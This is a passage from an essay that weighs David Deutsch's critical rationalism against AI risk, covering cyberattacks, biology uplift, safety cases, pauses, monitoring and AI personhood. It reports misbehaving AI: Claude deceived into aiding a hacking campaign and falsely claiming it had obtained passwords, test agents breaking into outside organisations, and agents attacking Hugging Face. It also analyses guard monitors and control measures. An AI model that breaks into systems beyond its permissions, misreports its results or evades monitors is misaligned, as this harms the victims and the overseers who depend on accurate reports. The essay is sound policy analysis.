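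The campaign only partly supports the worry about borrowed skill. The attackers were professionals, so Claude saved them labour more than it taught them new skills. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which suggests that such a campaign needs little invention. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic caught them, closed their accounts and used Claude to analyse the evidence. All these figures come from Anthropic, which had reasons to show that it was vigilant and that its product was powerful.

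So far, expertise in biology has been harder to get from AI. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. The main tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with language models (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of those without (about five). This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quickly turn anyone into a virologist. Handling cells and liquids takes practice, so a novice can perform a technique badly even when a model has described it correctly.

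The trial can't rule out a smaller effect. If language models had raised the success rate by half, from 6.6 to 9.9 per cent, a group of about 77 people would still have produced four successes or fewer roughly one time in nine. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial has used the much stronger ones of 2026.

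Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible. A novice lacks hands-on skill, which a model can't easily supply, whereas a government laboratory has plenty of skilled staff but may lack what a model offers, such as quick access to methods from an unfamiliar field. This is awkward for Deutsch, because he says open societies must outpace hostile states, and a model could partly make up for those states' lack of criticism.

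The same abilities help defenders. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The competing systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In software, defenders can hope to get ahead for good, because once they remove a flaw from every copy of a program, no attacker can use it again. But the competition also showed that finding flaws is easier than repairing them, and an attacker only needs to find them.

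### A race over software flaws

The outcome of that race depends partly on how soon attackers get models as good as the defenders'. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and remove its safeguards.

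Suppose a company builds a new frontier model that can find thousands of unknown flaws, and at first gives it only to trusted defenders. They need six months to repair what it reveals. Attackers wait for an equally good open-weight model. The length of their opening is the repair time minus the delay, or zero if the delay is longer. A few changes to the assumptions give very different results:

| How attackers get the ability | Delay | Repair time | Attackers' opening |
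|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, shorter estimate | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Open-weight model, longer estimate | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| The frontier model itself, by theft or deception | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Open-weight model, shorter estimate, with faster repairs | 4 months | 3 months | None |

Both of the institute's figures are plausible, so we can't tell from them alone whether defenders would win. The result depends first on whether attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. The spies who used Claude didn't wait, because they deceived the model that Anthropic was selling, so their delay was close to zero. Keeping a model from the public helps only if the company also keeps it from thieves and from people who lie about what they want it for.

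The second is that six months is long enough for everyone who matters. Writing a repair may take an afternoon, but hospitals, water companies and small firms then have to install it, and some run equipment that nobody has updated for years. If nine organisations in ten finish within six months, the average looks good, but the tenth is still open to attack. Publishing the repair can make things worse for a while, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw.

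The race also repeats with each new model. Suppose a new frontier model arrives every two months, each one reveals flaws that the last one missed, and the delay is four months. Attackers then get a two-month opening for each model, and each opening begins as the previous one closes, so they always have one. Defenders could still come out ahead if each model found fewer new flaws than the one before, which might happen if programs contain a limited number of serious flaws. But companies keep writing new software, much of it now with the help of AI, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

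The length of an opening also doesn't determine how much harm attackers do in it. They might be able to rob a bank in two months but need longer to plan an attack on a power grid. The institute's estimate comes from tests, and a group with few computers might take longer than four months to turn an open-weight model into a working weapon.

Defenders would find the race harder to win in biology. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. If defenders needed eleven months to prepare for a new threat and attackers were seven months behind them, people would be unprotected for at least four months, and a disease released in that time could keep spreading afterwards.

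## What would critical rationalism recommend for dangerous AI that is not a person?

If attackers can copy the defenders' best tools within months, faster progress can't be the whole defence. For AI that is not a person, Deutsch recommends ordinary engineering to a standard that society sets by political debate, as with driverless cars. This fits critical rationalism, because good engineers guess at a design, try hard to make it fail, and keep what survives. But the method depends on conditions that a car meets much better than a general-purpose agent does.

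### What engineers need

A standard such as "ten times fewer deaths than human drivers cause" is useful only if somebody can measure the deaths. Suppose fatal accidents happen at random at a rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. To be fairly sure that the true rate is below *r*, engineers therefore need about

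*n* = 3/*r*

miles without a death. On American roads somebody dies roughly once in every 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than this, and 3 billion to show that they were ten times better. A large fleet can eventually drive that far, and its engineers can learn from minor crashes on the way.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's tasks. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If break-ins fell at random among the runs, a reviewer who checked only 10,000 would have had about a 65 per cent chance of seeing none. The rare situations that make a car crash mostly come up by chance, but a person who wants to do harm can search for the one request in a million that gets past an agent's training, and then repeat it all day.

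To learn from accidents, engineers also need people to survive and notice them. Railways became safer because investigators could examine each wreck and change the signals or the brakes. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, so they could have learned nothing if Anthropic hadn't told them.

Finally, engineers need to know roughly how people will use the machine. Testers can list the hazards a car may encounter on a road, such as ice, fog and children chasing a ball, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that will attempt whatever its user types in.

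One way round this is to make AI systems more specialised. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker asks why anyone would keep hoping that ChatGPT will drive, when specialised machines are so much more efficient. Deutsch expects general machines to win because they are cheaper, but his example of the washing machine suggests a compromise. The chip inside could run any program, and it is safe because the manufacturer lets it run only one. A company could likewise sell a general model as an agent that writes a hospital's letters, with access only to the appointments system. Engineers could then list most of what it might get wrong. These limits would remove much of what makes agents attractive to buyers, so the company might not impose them unless the political standard required it.

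### Arguments that critics can attack

Where disasters are too rare for statistics alone to show that a system is safe, some industries also ask for a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of North Sea oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. AI companies have started to publish similar documents, such as the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in its safety policy of February 2026.

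A critical rationalist should like safety cases, because they give critics something definite to refute. If a company argues that its model is too weak to break into a bank, testers can ask the model to try. If the company argues that its monitoring would catch an attempt, testers can try to get one past the monitors. Deutsch's standard for explanations also helps identify a bad safety case. A company might attribute every good test result to the model's alignment and every bad one to a faulty test environment. That explanation fits any result, so it gives no reason to trust the model.

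A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. They were looking for confirmation, which Popper thought anyone can find for almost any theory. A safety case therefore needs critics who would be pleased to find a flaw in it, and a company's own staff have little reason to be pleased.

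Outside evaluators can supply some of this criticism. Those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face differed from OpenAI on some points. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

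Popper would have worried about that last point. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who ought to rule. He valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. *the beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), a blog post about Deutsch's book, treats democracy as a special case of progress, in which people can replace a leader as they replace an idea. By Popper's standard, AI safety shouldn't depend on companies having conscientious leaders, but at present it largely does. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody outside the company could hold it to that pledge.

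More checks don't always help. Deutsch told Patel that America's checks and balances are an amazing intellectual achievement but have the terrible defect of spreading responsibility until nobody is to blame for anything. He thinks the British system is better because it concentrates blame on the government, though he calls it far from optimal. AI testing could easily develop the American defect. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing firm, so each could blame the other. An evaluator who can only write reports adds one more party to share the blame. If Deutsch is right about governments, each dangerous test should have one named person who can stop it and who loses their job if it goes badly wrong.

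### Errors that nobody can undo

Popper recommended piecemeal reform for a similar reason. Reformers can't foresee all the results of their changes, so they should make each change small enough that they can tell what it caused and reverse it if it goes badly. This works only if someone survives to reverse it. Suppose companies release a hundred new systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If people can recover from such accidents, they should expect about one, and can learn from it. If a single accident would end civilisation, the chance of surviving all hundred releases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

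Deutsch's own ethics supports the same conclusion. In a passage included in Quotewise, a collection of quotations, he wonders whether "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, with all the others following from it. Anyone who takes this idea seriously has a strong reason to be careful with a system that could disable the people or institutions that would correct its mistakes.

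Deutsch has also accepted, in principle, that people may stop dangerous research for a time. Gain-of-function researchers alter pathogens to learn what would make them more dangerous. Their work could help prevent an epidemic, but it could also start one by accident. Patel asked whether Deutsch's belief in open-ended science would let him say that some of this research should stop. Deutsch said it wouldn't, but that it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure first, just as chemists might improve their plastic hoses before running reagents through them. He regarded this as a scheduling problem. Patel then asked about forbidding the existing research until the laboratories met a certain standard. "Yes, in principle, that will be reasonable," Deutsch said.

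He remained very suspicious of any demand that *all* laboratories stop and meet a criterion. He suspected that the stop would be unnecessary and the criterion inappropriate, because the right precautions depend on the research. He admitted that he didn't know how these laboratories work, but he thought a leak would most likely come from an infected staff member walking out of the front door, and a rule about equipment might do nothing to prevent that.

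The pauses at AI companies in 2026 mostly resemble the kind of stop Deutsch accepted, because each company stopped its own work for a reason connected with that work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company suspended some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's pause shows why Deutsch is still wary. On 31 August the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations as well as some of its riskier training. Stopping the evaluations removed their danger, but the company also lost whatever it would have learned from them.

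Deutsch objects to general stops because he dislikes the precautionary principle, which he defines in *The Principle of Optimism* as "avoiding everything not known to be safe" and also calls blind pessimism. He argues against it in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Past civilisations were so poor and ignorant that their caution about new ideas did them great harm, and we can't be sure that our own knowledge doesn't have equally dangerous gaps. If we want to be safe, we should therefore innovate, since that policy would always have helped in the past.

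This is a good argument against caution as a habit. It is a weaker argument against caution about a technology that could destroy humanity, because no past civilisation had one, and if any had used it to do so, nobody would be here to record it. Deutsch also defines blind optimism as proceeding "as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen". A company that releases a more capable agent because the last one caused no disaster comes close to blind optimism.

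In the same passage, Deutsch praises optimism with a story that, surprisingly, supports delay. A prisoner sentenced to death gets a year's postponement by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. He has no idea how, but within the year the king may die, or the prisoner may escape or think of a conjuring trick. Deutsch admires him for leaving room for ideas he can't yet imagine. The prisoner could do this only because he had gained time. People who want more time before companies build the next generation of agents can make the same case, provided somebody uses the time to look for solutions.

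Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would have helped doctors find a cure a year sooner, no later reform can bring back the patients who die in that year. A worldwide ban enforced by police would also be the sort of sweeping change Popper warned against, because it might be very hard to abolish if it proved to be a mistake. Following his advice would therefore mean limited, temporary stops with a stated purpose, and the greatest caution where the harm would be permanent.

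### Similar advice from other starting points

Much of this advice does not depend on Deutsch's theory of persons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform society, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, and giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

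Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the paper clip maximizer on practical grounds. A firm wouldn't let a system make decisions of great consequence until it had proved reliable in less important work, and a system that interpreted its instructions as foolishly as the maximizer does would fail long before then. This is more useful here than Deutsch's argument that a person can revise any goal, because it applies to a machine that can't. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, when nobody had trusted them with consequential work, so a trial period protects people only if the system can't escape it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had neglected the ordinary controls they recommend, and that the same models behaved far better once OpenAI applied those controls.

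Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI without agency, which he calls Scientist AI. It would have no goals in the world. It would form theories about the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities, as a weather model gives the chance of rain. In the short term, people could use it to check what AI agents are about to do. It would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

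In Deutsch's view, "scientist" is the wrong word. If the system created new explanations, it would be a person, and using it as a guard would be slavery. If it didn't, it could only weigh explanations that people had already thought of. But a guard rarely needs new explanations. Existing knowledge is enough to recognise, for example, that an agent shouldn't run unauthorised code on another company's servers. A guard would be least reliable against a kind of attack that nobody had imagined.

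The guard would also need to be extremely accurate. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guard catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but also stops 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions it would stop about 101, of which only one would be harmful. A person who has to review those alarms will soon be tempted to approve everything. Even a predictor without goals can be harmful in some uses, because anyone can ask it which step would best achieve some aim, carry out the step, and ask again.

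### Forecasts of doom and forecasts of safety

Deutsch and his followers often use an argument of Popper's against predictions of catastrophe. What people learn strongly affects the course of history, and nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific means, because anyone who could would already have made them. So nobody can predict the course of history. Deutsch calls claims to do so prophecy, to distinguish them from predictions that follow from a good explanation. In a line quoted in noah's notes, he says that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect.

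Deutsch applies this to the popular question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. He told Walker that any answer leads into a trap. Anyone who says zero is claiming that nothing could ever change their mind. Anyone who says one in a million will be told that this is far too high a risk of human extinction, and that people must therefore do whatever is necessary to prevent it. He thinks the argument is about somebody's state of mind, and that the real probability is unknowable. Pinker was more charitable. He thinks that putting numbers on beliefs and betting on them can keep people honest, except where they know so little that they are just picking numbers.

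The obvious objection is that Popper's argument also rules out confident forecasts of safety, since predicting either safety or doom means predicting whether people will discover a defence in time. Deutsch doesn't always follow this rule himself. In the same dialogue he calls the fear of AI doom a fashion that is passing, and guesses that AGI is still a very long way off. Guessing when somebody will discover how to write an AGI is predicting the growth of knowledge. His comparison of AGI safety research with starship safety research depends on that guess, because if the discovery came next year, people would wish they had started the research sooner.

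Deutsch can reply that he offers no forecast of safety. Michael Berry (2011), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, observed that its optimism rests on confidence in people's inventiveness and not on "Panglossian reassurance". Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons don't rule out our starting to decline tomorrow. He also thinks people can act rationally without probabilities. When President Kennedy proposed going to the moon, the spacecraft required alloys that nobody had invented, so nobody could calculate the chance of success. People could still judge that the goal was worth pursuing and that no law of nature stood in the way. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it helps less with a decision about dangerous AI, because supporters of the moon project could have tried again if it had failed, and a failure with dangerous AI might not allow a second attempt.

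Popper's argument also has less force against predictions about the machine itself. Deutsch says that nobody can prove beforehand what an AGI will never think, and he presents this as a difference from an AI. This implies that people could, in principle, prove such limits for an AI that is not a person. If so, engineers might one day be able to guarantee limits on a dangerous AI of this kind. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model today, and no proof about the model would cover what creative people might do with it.

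### Telling a tool from a person

All these controls assume that the system is a tool. If it were a person, many of them would be serious wrongs. Even the testing might be one. The engineering approach depends on constantly testing a system and trying to make it fail, but Deutsch expects that any testing in the process of creating an AGI "risks being counterproductive, even immoral", as in the education of humans. Since the treatment he recommends for a tool is much like the treatment he condemns for a person, someone has to decide whether the system is a person.

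Deutsch offers no behavioural test for whether an AI is a person. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he points out that programmers could easily make a computer pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it can use a mirror to learn facts about itself. The computer would then be self-aware in the behavioural sense but no closer to being a person. According to The Decoder, he also says that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, although he would accept Altman's imaginary GPT-8, which solves quantum gravity, as convincing. Most humans would fail that standard, and so might a newly created person whom a company was already putting to work.

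Some controls are much less troubling than others if people get this wrong:

| Control | What it would be if the system were a person |
|---|---|
| Limiting which accounts and machines it can use | What employers do to human staff |
| Recording its actions for an auditor | What banks do to their traders |
| Reading all of its reasoning | A grave invasion of privacy |
| Switching it off and keeping a copy | Imprisonment, though people could restart it and compensate it |
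| Retraining it until it stops having certain thoughts | The mental shackling that Deutsch calls slavery |
| Deleting every copy | Killing |

A cautious company could rely as far as possible on the controls near the top and avoid the last one. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. This costs little and lets the company bring back a model if retiring it proves to be a mistake. It doesn't satisfy Deutsch's principle, because a person who owns nothing and can't leave is a slave even under a considerate master. Developers also can't simply give up retraining, because it is their main way of correcting a tool that misbehaves.

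The opposite mistake, treating a tool as a person, could be dangerous for everyone else. In *The Deutsch Files III*, Naval asks about a mind that is copied a billion times. Deutsch says people would have to modify the rule of one person, one vote. He thinks this won't be a big problem, given goodwill. But if the copies were really tools, whoever controlled them would control all their votes, along with any property the law let them own.

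Deutsch's best reply is that people should judge a system by an explanation of how it works, not by its behaviour. He denies that ChatGPT is creative because of how he thinks such programs work, regardless of what text they produce about themselves. This is the right kind of reason, but it depends on a good explanation of creativity, and by his own account nobody has one yet. Until somebody does, a company that profits from calling its system a tool shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it is a tool.

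Deutsch's views suggest that, for now, the computing power used in training could roughly separate systems that are not persons from those that might be. He told Naval that he is wary of proposals to regulate AGI by computing power. He guesses that an AGI wouldn't need much, and that he could write one on his own computer today if he knew how, so such rules might stop him from trying. But the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most closely regulated models at 10²⁵ calculations in training, which would take a home computer doing 10¹⁴ calculations a second more than 3,000 years. A rule like that would cover the huge trained systems that he thinks are not persons and leave him free to experiment. It would fail badly if he is wrong and the first artificial person emerges in one of those systems.
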